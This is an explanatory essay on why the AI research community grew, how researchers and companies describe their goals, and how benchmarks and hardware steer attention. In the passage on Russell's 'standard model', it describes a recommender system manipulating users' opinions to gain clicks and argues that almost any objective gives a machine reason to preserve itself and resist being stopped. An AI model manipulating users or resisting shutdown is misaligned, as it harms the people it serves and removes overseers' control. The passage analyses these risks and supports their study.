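Visible technical success probably started the expansion. The main evidence is its timing, which fits better than that of the alternatives. NeurIPS attendance grew by about 11% a year between 2010 and 2012, then by 19%, 29% and 49% in the next three years. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined 106,622 papers from 13 conferences and found that the numbers of papers and authors both turned sharply upward from 2015. Three years after 2012 is a reasonable delay for people to change topic, run experiments and publish.

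It is unclear how much ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, contributed to the community's growth. The five conferences Khanbayov and Kurban studied published at most 340 papers a year on language models through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, the technique behind most image generators, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. But machine translation, once a central topic at ACL, stopped growing, which suggests that many existing researchers switched topics.

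The total grew more slowly in percentage terms after 2021. Khanbayov and Kurban's yearly counts give growth of 34% a year from 2017 to 2021 and 26% a year from 2021 to 2025. They describe an acceleration from 2022, but this is true only of the number of papers the conferences added each year. Language models certainly changed what people worked on, but it is much harder to say whether they brought in more newcomers than the field would have attracted anyway.

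Company hiring may also have contributed to the growth. Good salaries give students a reason to choose machine learning over, say, databases, and give physicists a reason to retrain. Li and colleagues suggest that industrial demand drove the rise in authors, though they don't test the idea. Rathinam and Kinoshita's job-posting data show that the demand exists. But hiring can also reduce the number of papers, because a company may hire a productive academic and then publish little of her work. Industry produced only 11.5% of AI publications worldwide in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, though its share in the United States was 24.6%.

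Universities produced 68.1%, and doctoral students do much of the experimental work in a university lab, so growth in doctoral training is a likely cause of the rise in authors, although the evidence is circumstantial. It would also explain why the growth has lasted so long. A student who started a doctorate because of AlexNet would have finished in about 2018, and some of those graduates now supervise students of their own.

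Government programmes matter most in China. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Government institutions also do much of the research themselves, producing 25.1% of China's AI publications in 2024 according to Stanford HAI, about twice the worldwide share of 12.4%. China had 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, so its highly cited work has grown as well as its total output.

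A dispute in March 2026 showed how closely official bodies in China tie rewards to particular conferences. NeurIPS had announced it could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions, and several Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology, a state-backed body, stopped funding travel to NeurIPS 2026 and said it would no longer count the conference's papers as representative work in its evaluations. These details come from *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. NeurIPS apologised and rewrote the policy within days. The episode is evidence that funding and evaluation rules influence where Chinese researchers publish. It is weaker evidence that such rules increase the number of researchers. The 2017 plan can't have started the worldwide boom,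 because NeurIPS attendance had already tripled between 2012 and 2016.

Free code and data have made it much easier to start doing AI research. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to check 52,328 experimental papers and found that, between 2014 and 2024, the share with publicly available code rose from 13% to 69% and the share using open datasets rose from 68% to 91%. With both, a student can run someone else's experiment, confirm that it works and begin changing it. An earlier replication project, which they cite, reproduced six of seven studies that shared code and data, but only five of fifteen that shared data alone. Those samples are tiny, but the direction is plausible because it is hard to rebuild a method from its written description.

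Newcomers all over the world have used this access. The United States' share of AI projects with at least ten stars on GitHub fell from nearly 80% in 2011 to 31.7% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Model uploads to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. Open code was still uncommon in 2014, when attendance was already climbing quickly, so it seems to have helped sustain the boom rather than start it.

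These causes also reinforce one another. A striking result attracts investment, the investment pays for jobs, and the jobs attract students who publish more results and share more code. Because all of these have risen together, nobody can separate their contributions from the trends alone, and Khanbayov and Kurban explicitly decline to do so.

### Fewer researchers are moving to the United States

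The United States has long drawn researchers from abroad, but fewer are now moving there. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year alone. These figures imply that arrivals in 2024 were still at about 55% of their 2017 level, so roughly half of the decline happened in the last year.

Net flow (arrivals minus departures), by contrast, peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. These figures are twelve-month averages, apparently of monthly moves, which would mean a net gain of about 3,900 people a year at the peak and about 310 a year in 2025. Canada went from strong inflows around 2020 to a net loss of 7.1 in 2025, and India had the largest net loss, 16.9.

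These figures come from Zeki and leave out China, so they are a poor guide to movement between the two countries that matter most. Some of the latest drop may also be due to publication lag, since a person who moved last autumn may not yet have published from the new address. Stanford HAI mentions immigration policy and the location of investment as relevant context but does not measure the effect of either.

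Migration affects where researchers work far more than how many there are. Even at its 2022 peak rate, migration to the United States would add less than 2% a year to Zeki's current total for the country. If migration keeps falling, it would affect American companies and universities more than the size of the world's AI research community.

### Why papers have become a worse guide to people

Researchers' careers depend on publishing. The Chinese evaluation rules make this unusually explicit, but a doctoral student anywhere who wants a job at a good lab needs papers at well-known conferences. That encourages people to split one project into two papers, or to join more projects as minor co-authors. NeurIPS addressed a related problem in its 2026 workshops by limiting each person to two proposals as an organiser and each proposal to eight organisers.

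AI writing tools reduce the work each paper requires. The best evidence comes from the NeurIPS position paper track, which accepts arguments about the field instead of experimental results. For 2026, its chairs required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. They then ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-generated text, and NeurIPS (2026) published the results on 2 June.

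Pangram splits a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a passage if the probability exceeds 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of passages flagged. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%, compared with 8.2% in 2025. A score of 100% does not mean that AI wrote every word, because a flagged passage can include sentences written by a person.

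For that reason the chairs repeated the test with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. When the chairs tried this stricter version on ten papers that ChatGPT had written entirely, only seven scored 90% or more, so it probably misses some offenders. False alarms seem rarer. None of the permitted uses that the chairs tested, such as proofreading, set off the detector, although they tested only ten samples. Papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, all scored below 50%.

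The chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review. They rejected 77 of these solely because they scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with several solo papers or another rejected submission. The remaining 22 scored at least 50% and had authors who had denied using AI or declared nothing. For another 123 papers (12.7%), the chairs gave authors until 15 June to prove, with earlier drafts, that the ideas were their own.

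These papers account for much of the track's apparent growth. NeurIPS received nearly 700 position papers in 2025, so 969 is a rise of about 40%. Excluding the 178 rejected papers reduces the rise to about 13%, and excluding the other 123 as well eliminates it. A fair comparison would also exclude AI-written papers from the 2025 total, which would restore some of the growth. Even so, using this track's submission counts to estimate how many more people had taken up AI research would have given a badly wrong answer.

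Position papers are probably an extreme case, because a language model can produce an argument without running an experiment. In its evaluations and datasets track, where authors have to build or test something, NeurIPS found that only 2.1% of a sample of 2026 submissions scored 100%. The share scoring 90% or more was 9.3%, up from 0.8% the year before.

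## What AI researchers say they are trying to build

Hundreds of thousands of people publish AI research, and they may not all share the aim of making AI systems as capable as possible. Their "aim" could mean what individual researchers want, what their employers say they exist to do, or which results win publication, funding and customers. These can differ within a single job. A doctoral student may care mostly about diagnosing cancer, work in a lab whose stated mission is to understand intelligence, and publish a paper whose main selling point is a higher score on an image benchmark.

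### From Dartmouth to the "standard model"

The founders of the field were ambitious, but they wrote as scientists testing an idea. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Their seven topics included networks of artificial neurons, creativity and machines that improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer. They proposed no particular application and did not discuss what might go wrong.

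Later researchers were much more cautious about this ambition. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell describe the change in their chapter on ethics and safety for AAAI's (2025) report on the future of AI research. The field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and before deep learning took off, even many machine learning researchers avoided calling their work artificial intelligence and left speculation about very capable machines to outsiders such as Nick Bostrom. So for long periods, much of the field was not openly pursuing human-level intelligence.

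The definition that became common in textbooks does not mention human-level intelligence either. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Peter Norvig build the subject around rational agents, systems that perceive their surroundings and act to get the best expected outcome. Such an agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

expected score = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given a) × U(outcome)

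where P is a probability and U is the score that the designer assigned to each outcome. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell called this approach the "standard model" of AI. People build a machine that optimises, give it an objective and switch it on.

Russell's objection is that people are bad at writing down the objective, U. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food did too. A modern example is a recommendation system designed to maximise clicks. It can get more clicks by learning what users like, but also by gradually changing the users, for instance by steering them towards conspiracy theories. The objective doesn't include leaving people's opinions alone, so the system gives that no weight. A more capable optimiser makes this problem worse because it is better at finding routes to a high score that nobody thought of. In the AAAI report, Conitzer and Russell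 add that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, which could make it hard to stop.

Russell proposes instead that the machine be left uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If the robot lets her veto the plan first, and she knows which case applies, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore does better by leaving her in control of the off switch. A robot that was certain of its objective would gain nothing from asking her. The argument depends on the owner judging her own interests correctly, which people often fail to do.

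The standard model is a way of designing machines, and researchers can use it without wanting machines to be as capable as possible. But it encourages them to judge success by the score. If the objective comes from somewhere else, their job is to optimise it better, and a higher score counts as progress almost regardless of what it represents.

### What authors praise in their papers

The best evidence that researchers judge their work this way comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022), a close reading of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and recorded every property treated as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier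 literature, which they deliberately looked for, and added other values as they found them.

Performance appeared in 96 of the 100 papers, usually as a better score than earlier methods on some dataset. Generalisation appeared in 89, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight papers mentioned no need outside the research community, and only four argued rigorously that their work would meet one. Ninety-eight did not mention possible harm, although some of the 100 were about face-swapping or identifying people in images.

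Authors generally valued efficiency as a way to increase capability, because it let them train bigger models or use more data with the same resources. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency valued needing few resources.

The annotators agreed more about how papers dealt with society's needs and harm than about which values they contained, so the findings on society and harm are more reliable. Pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of judgments about individual values, but this probably overstates their consistency, because most of the 75 values they looked for are absent from any given sentence. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.45 for which values a paper contained, 0.60 for how well it connected its work to society's needs, and 0.79 for how far it discussed harm.

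Researchers can value good performance without wanting to maximise capability. Birhane and colleagues illustrate performance with randomly chosen sentences, one of which is about "robust accuracy", a measure of whether a classifier still works when someone tampers with its inputs. A safety researcher who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests more often will also report a score higher than the previous method's.

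The sample is also biased, because authors write conference papers to persuade reviewers, and other researchers decide which ones to cite. The 100 most cited papers are good evidence of what the community rewards but much weaker evidence of why researchers did the work. The papers are also old. NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss broader impacts in 2020, so the share of papers that don't mention harm is almost certainly lower now, although a compulsory paragraph may not reflect much thought.

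*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. The researchers labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, then built word lists to detect them automatically. Computer vision researchers emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty, which fits the earlier result. But researchers in computer architecture and operating systems also emphasised performance, so the emphasis is partly a habit of engineers in general. Mentions of seven of the ten values rose in AI subfields over the decade, perhaps because researchers became better at advertising their work.

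This larger study by Jiang and colleagues can't show whether AI researchers now pay more attention to society. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling themselves, and it missed values that authors expressed subtly. They also found that authors mostly mentioned real-world uses in their introductions, which the larger study did not include.

### Company missions and how companies define success

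Society comes up much more often in AI companies' statements than in these papers. OpenAI stated in its 2018 charter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, though its exact definition is disputed. Anthropic has described its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and Google DeepMind has described its own in similar terms. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. The Chinese company DeepSeek has sounded more like a research institute, saying it wants to unravel the mystery of AGI.

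Most of these companies present very capable AI as a way to benefit people, and none describes capability as valuable regardless of its effects. Such missions rule out very little, because a company can describe almost any gain in capability as a step towards that benefit.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports of a private agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to those reports, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

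A system could easily meet one definition and not the other. If it did most jobs better than people but competitors forced its price down to cost, it would meet the charter's definition but not the contract's. A much narrower system that made a fortune in advertising could do the reverse. Neither definition requires the system to benefit anyone outside the company.

Smaller AGI projects were common before the present boom, and their stated aims were similarly benevolent. A 2017 survey by Seth Baum, based mainly on public statements, found 45, and a 2020 update by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum found 72. The most common stated goals in the 2017 survey were to help humanity and to advance knowledge. Even 72 projects could have employed only a small part of the research community, so most AI researchers then were probably not working on anything its leaders called AGI.

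### What researchers answer in surveys

Researchers' own goals are hard to establish because surveys have mostly asked for forecasts or worries. AAAI came closest to asking about goals in a survey for its 2025 report. Slightly over 55% of respondents, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. Of these, 47% said it was essential for research on AI reasoning to focus on human-level reasoning, and 41.6% said it was valuable. For reasoning in particular domains, 42.8% said a focus was essential and 49.6% said it was valuable. Most of these respondents evidently wanted both general and specialised systems.

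*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes two results on AGI from the same survey. 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly.

The second result is less impressive than it looks, because few people would tell a survey that they prefer AGI to an acceptable level of risk. Someone could also sincerely want both AGI and acceptable risk. It is perhaps more surprising that almost a quarter chose AGI.

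The Decoder reported the first result under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, which is too broad a claim for a survey of 475 volunteers. Researchers can also doubt that a method will work and still want it to work. The respondents answered by early 2025, so they were judging much weaker systems than those of late 2026.

Opinions on safety come partly from people with a special interest in it. In the ethics and safety section of AAAI's survey, 71.88% of respondents supported technical research as a way to make AI safer, 60.62% supported regulation and 57.86% were concerned about a lack of resources for ethics research. Most of the percentages in that section correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160 (71.88% is 115 people, for example), so probably only about 160 people, a third of the total, chose to answer these questions.

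AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has surveyed a broader group on how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it does now. It defines this as research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. The share answering "more" or "much more" was 49% in 2016, 69% in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and 70% in the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). This is the clearest evidence that most AI researchers do not want capability to come first regardless of the consequences. But the question is about society's priorities, and respondents may want more safety research but prefer that other people do it.

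Other answers in the 2023 survey depended heavily on wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations could be fully automated by 2116. The two dates should be fairly close, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet they are 69 years apart. Respondents also estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Between 38% and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the version of the question.

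O'Donovan and colleagues think questions like these misrepresent researchers' views, because they present researchers as experts on the future and hide how much researchers disagree. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival. In mid-2024 they ran their own survey and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories by hand. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 3% of respondents named existential risk.

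The two surveys do not really contradict each other. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction in the distant future may still worry more about fraud, because it is happening now. She would then leave out extinction if asked for her single greatest worry, but she might give it more thought than usual if a question mentioned it. O'Donovan and colleagues also put another 4% of respondents in a separate category for worries about "alignment and control", and some of them may have had similar catastrophes in mind.

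Most AI researchers are optimistic. In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, compared with 57% of the public in a separate British survey. But O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a study of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share who were simply positive.

Few of the people invited to these surveys answered them.

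| Survey | When people answered | Who took part | Responses | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Late 2023 | Authors at leading AI conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 4.3% |
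| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | AAAI's community, about 20% of them students | 475 | Unknown |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 99,516 people they contacted, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% remained in the final analysis.

It is possible to check how much this matters. Suppose that people who wanted more safety research were twice as likely to answer the 2023 survey as everyone else. If p is their true share of the community, their share of the answers would be

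2p / (1 + p)

Setting this equal to 0.70 gives p = 0.54, so even then a small majority would want more safety research. Moderate bias would also leave the 3% who worried most about existential risk a small minority. If they were half as likely to respond as other people, their true share would be about 6%.

A bigger problem is that most respondents to these surveys are academics. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and in AAAI's, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. The people who train frontier models are a tiny part of the community and could hold very different views without noticeably changing these averages.

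### Whether general intelligence should be the goal

Researchers disagree about whether AGI should be the goal, as well as whether anyone can build it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who include researchers at universities, Google and Hugging Face, argue that the research community should stop treating AGI as its guiding goal. They mainly object that nobody agrees what AGI is, so the word creates an illusion of consensus. Two people can both support "building AGI" when one wants a scientific theory of intelligence and the other wants software that replaces office workers.

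A vague goal also leads to poor science, because researchers can interpret almost any result as progress towards it. "General" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, according to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. It can mean that a system performs a wide variety of tasks, handles data unlike its training data, or performs in ways that surprise people. A system can improve in one of these ways and get worse in another.

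Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that a definition of intelligence includes choices about what is worth doing, even when its inventors regard it as purely technical. OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work is an example. By that standard, a system that cares well for a relative at home might count for little, because nobody pays for that work. They think people outside computer science should have more say in such choices, and that researchers should pursue many specific goals instead of one general one.

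Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider whether a better definition of AGI would solve these problems. They discuss a 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues for levels of AGI, similar to the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Such standards would let people debate particular abilities and the risks that come with them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this may avoid some of the problems, and they do not claim that a good definition is impossible.

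They give two reasons for rejecting it anyway, and the second is stronger. The first is that a single unifying goal conflicts with their recommendation to pursue many goals, which will only persuade someone who already accepts that recommendation. Second, they argue that the word has so much cultural weight that careful definitions won't stop people from using it to promise utopia, or threaten disaster, when they want money and power. The gap between OpenAI's published definition and the one in its reported contract supports this.

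They then suggest that if the field needs one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. This goal is at least as vague as AGI, and the companies building AGI already say it is theirs. The recommendation to be specific seems more useful. Outsiders can tell whether a team has reached a goal such as "detect this cancer earlier, in these hospitals, without more false alarms."

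This criticism doesn't fully address the practical case for general systems. One model that can write, translate and program may be cheaper to develop than hundreds of separate tools, and a company can want it for that reason without any theory of intelligence. If so, dropping the word AGI would make the debate clearer but might not change what companies build.

### What competition rewards

Someone can help to maximise capability without having that as a personal aim. For example, an engineer might join an AI company because she hopes it will speed up drug discovery. The company's mission is to benefit humanity. But customers choose models partly for their programming ability, so managers give more compute to teams that improve it, and she spends the year helping to make a model better at programming. She still cares about drug discovery, and her managers may sincerely believe in the mission.

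Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "goal lottery" for cases where incentives, circumstances or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal without good scientific, engineering or social reasons. They cite Sara Hooker's argument that deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips good at parallel processing had become widely available. Before that, researchers had neglected deep learning for decades while the AI industry invested heavily in expert systems. Another of their examples is the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which bring money and reputation even when they poorly predict how a model will perform in use.

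These pressures also affect universities. One respondent to AAAI's survey complained that their students graduate and do the opposite of what the world needs. Some of those students presumably share their teacher's values but took the best job available.

The claim that the field aims to maximise capability therefore describes what the field rewards much better than what its members say they want. Performance appeared in 96 of the 100 influential papers that Birhane and colleagues read, while 70% of researchers in the 2023 survey wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Persuading the other 30% might change less than one would hope, because reviewers, employers and investors would still reward the same results.

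## How a growing field converges on the same problems

Newcomers to a growing field may crowd onto well-known problems, even though a field with ten times as many researchers could study ten times as many problems. This could happen because nobody can read everything, a shared score is the easiest way to judge a stranger's work, and the best tools tend to suit methods that many people already use.

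### Limited attention

Someone who reads 200 papers a year can cover 20% of a field that publishes 1,000, but only 0.2% of one that publishes 100,000. The easiest papers to choose are the ones she has already heard of.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that a large number of new papers makes it harder for new ideas to spread. Overloaded reviewers and readers make sense of a new paper by comparing it with famous ones, so authors present their work as an extension of something famous and avoid ideas they can't present that way. New ideas also interfere with one another, which Chu and Evans explain by comparing a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall slowly, one occasionally starts an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small avalanches interrupt one another and none gets far. An idea that would have spread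 gradually from a few readers to the whole field may similarly be lost among hundreds of others.

Chu and Evans tested this by comparing subjects and years with few papers to those with many. They used about 90.6 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, taken from the Web of Science, a database that divides research into 241 subjects.

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
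|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
| New papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Citations going to the top 1% of papers, electrical engineering only | – | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Citations going to the bottom half of papers, electrical engineering only | – | 43.7% | just over 20% |

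A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. Few new papers became famous in large fields, and those that did became famous unusually quickly. Among papers from 1980 that eventually reached the most-cited 0.1%, the median time to get there was nine years in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and less than a year in one with 100,000.

Larger fields are usually older too, and may have settled on a few classic papers because they have matured. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans therefore controlled for the calendar year and for lasting differences between subjects. A tenfold increase in papers still raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing, compared with about 0.25 before the adjustment. They also followed individual authors in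 electrical engineering and found that the same person was about two percentage points more likely to cite a top paper when the field was ten times bigger, so newcomers who know only the classics can't explain the whole pattern.

AI partly fits the general pattern, which held for the large subjects in the data. It was one of the ten largest, but the data end barely two years after AlexNet, and AI's central topics have since changed in a way that a stagnant field's shouldn't. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, suggests this may be because tools that a small laboratory can easily check for itself, such as deep learning or the gene-editing method CRISPR, can still spread rapidly through a large field.

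A field can also keep advancing while its most-cited papers stay the same. As Chu and Evans acknowledge, the most-cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and had been the most cited every year since 1982, yet few people would call the field stagnant. Their study is strong evidence about where researchers direct their attention, but much weaker evidence about how quickly knowledge grows.

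### Why a shared score attracts a crowd

A benchmark lets people assess a result without reading much. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a typical benchmark as having tasks, a scoring rule, separate data for training and evaluation, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, for example, a model learns to recognise handwritten digits from one set of images, and researchers measure its accuracy on another.

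A reviewer who doesn't know the author or follow the mathematics can still see that a score of 97.1% on a standard benchmark is higher than 96.8%. This matters more as a field grows, because more submissions come from strangers and reviewers have less time for each. Doctoral students therefore have a reason to use the standard benchmark, which also lets them compare a new method with dozens of earlier ones. A student who designs her own test first has to convince reviewers that it measures something worthwhile, and then that her method does well on it. Each new result on the standard benchmark makes it slightly more useful to the next student, so growth favours the benchmarks that are already popular.

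With a shared benchmark, a wealthy institution can pay to collect and label the data, and everyone else can use them. People who disagree about theory can still agree on which method scored higher, without waiting years to resolve their dispute.

But a method can top a leaderboard by luck. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should replace scores as the centre of machine learning research, cites evidence that rankings often depend on the choice of test set. Small changes, including to the random numbers used to start training, can also shift scores by more than the reported improvement. More competitors make this worse. Suppose that 100 methods are equally good, but random variation gives each score a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The highest score will on average be about 0.75 points too high. With 1,000 methods, it will be almost 1 point too high.

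Reusing the same test data should also cause trouble, because researchers gradually learn which choices happen to suit it. Statisticians therefore recommend locking test data away. Machine learning researchers publish theirs online, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that reusing it worked anyway. For example, deep learning first won wide acceptance through a benchmark and turned out to be useful far beyond it.

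### Concentration on a few datasets

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how unevenly researchers use the available datasets. The data came from Papers With Code, a website that recorded which datasets papers used and for which tasks, such as face recognition or translation. The main sample covered 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets by 26,691 papers across 133 tasks.

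For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. With n datasets, each used x times, and a correction for small samples, the formula is

Gini = [n / (n − 1)] × [sum over all pairs (i, j) of |xᵢ − xⱼ|] / (2n × total uses)

where the sum counts each pair in both orders. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets used 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times would score exactly that. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

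Researchers keep making new datasets, but other researchers mostly keep using the famous ones. In more than half of the tasks, at least 62.5% of the datasets were made specifically for that task. Yet in more than half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of the papers that used a dataset used one made for a different task. In computer vision, the second figure was 71.9%. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers tested on datasets made for generating images.

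The datasets that account for over half of all recorded uses also came from just twelve institutions, mostly in the West. Large datasets are expensive to build and sometimes need private data, such as medical records, so some concentration is inevitable. It is more worrying when a popular dataset is flawed. Koch and colleagues found that face recognition researchers relied heavily on eight datasets, two of which their creators later withdrew.

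Researchers working on language tasks borrowed datasets much less often than those working on other tasks, and concentration rose more slowly, if at all. Language tasks also tended to be larger, with a median of 76 dataset uses against 55. If size alone caused concentration, one would expect it to rise faster in language tasks. Koch and colleagues suggest that text datasets may be easier to make, or that larger groups may be able to sustain their own datasets.

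Volunteers and automated searches compiled the study's records, which have gaps and errors, and the analysis stops in 2020. Developers now test language models on many benchmarks at once, so the same calculation could produce a different result today.

### How benchmarks helped deep learning take over

Benchmarks became central to AI when the field was in trouble, well before the present boom. Koch and Peterson (2024) trace this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using archives, 45 interviews and about 90,000 papers from 14 conferences.

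For about three decades after the Dartmouth workshop, the American military research agency now called DARPA gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. Those researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and had no shared way to settle the question. Officials often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and some assessed projects partly by whether the person presenting looked nervous. Much of the money disappeared when expert systems disappointed their customers in the late 1980s.

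DARPA then began funding narrower problems, such as translation and object recognition, and measuring progress by accuracy on shared data. Around the same time, David Aha, a graduate student, created a repository of datasets that anyone could download, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook. Researchers no longer had to agree on a theory of intelligence, because they could compare error rates. This helped statistical methods replace hand-written rules and made the field easier for newcomers to join.

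Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning benefited most from this system. In their view, it took over mainly because it made the best use of bigger datasets and faster computers, not because of any major intellectual advance. A team could reliably improve its score by making a neural network larger, whereas other methods gained less from extra data and computing power. According to a summary of their work in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), several alternatives, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly from around 2014. Once conferences expected a record score, improving a proven method became safer than developing a new one.

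This history also supports a more favourable view of benchmarks. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning used to carry a stigma. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without a striking result on ImageNet, the dataset of labelled photographs on which AlexNet won. A benchmark let an unpopular idea overtake established ones within months, which Chu and Evans would expect to be difficult in a crowded field.

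That route works only for ideas that can win on the existing test. If a method is slightly less accurate but easier to understand, a leaderboard that measures only accuracy gives it no credit for the second quality. A promising method may also lose at first because nobody has spent ten years refining it.

The benefits of convergence can still outweigh its drawbacks. Koch and Peterson criticize the resulting "monoculture", but they conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after adopting this narrow way of judging work, and largely because of it. If an approach is the best available, thousands of people improving it will probably achieve more than the same people divided among fifty weaker ones. But they may reach its limits with few alternatives ready.

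The interviews are good evidence of why DARPA and others adopted benchmarks, but nobody can know how AI would have developed without benchmarks. DARPA turned to them after funding collapsed, so growth in the number of researchers cannot be the original cause. Growth better explains why benchmarks became so hard to do without.

### The hardware lottery

An idea can also win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker (2020) calls this the hardware lottery in *The Hardware Lottery*. A good idea can likewise look like a failure because the right machine doesn't exist yet.

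Neural networks are the clearest case. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built an early version called the perceptron, which learned to classify simple images. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with a single layer cannot solve certain simple problems, such as telling whether exactly one of two switches is on. A network with more layers can, but it needs more computation, and the computers of the time could manage only toy examples.

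The calculations in a neural network are simple but extremely numerous. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, and none depends on the result of another. A processor that does them one at a time needs a million steps, while a chip with 1,000 small units working in parallel needs about a thousand. Graphics chips, which companies had developed to draw video games, work in parallel. By the late 1980s researchers had many-layered networks that could read handwritten digits. AlexNet was broadly a larger network of the same kind, trained on two graphics cards.

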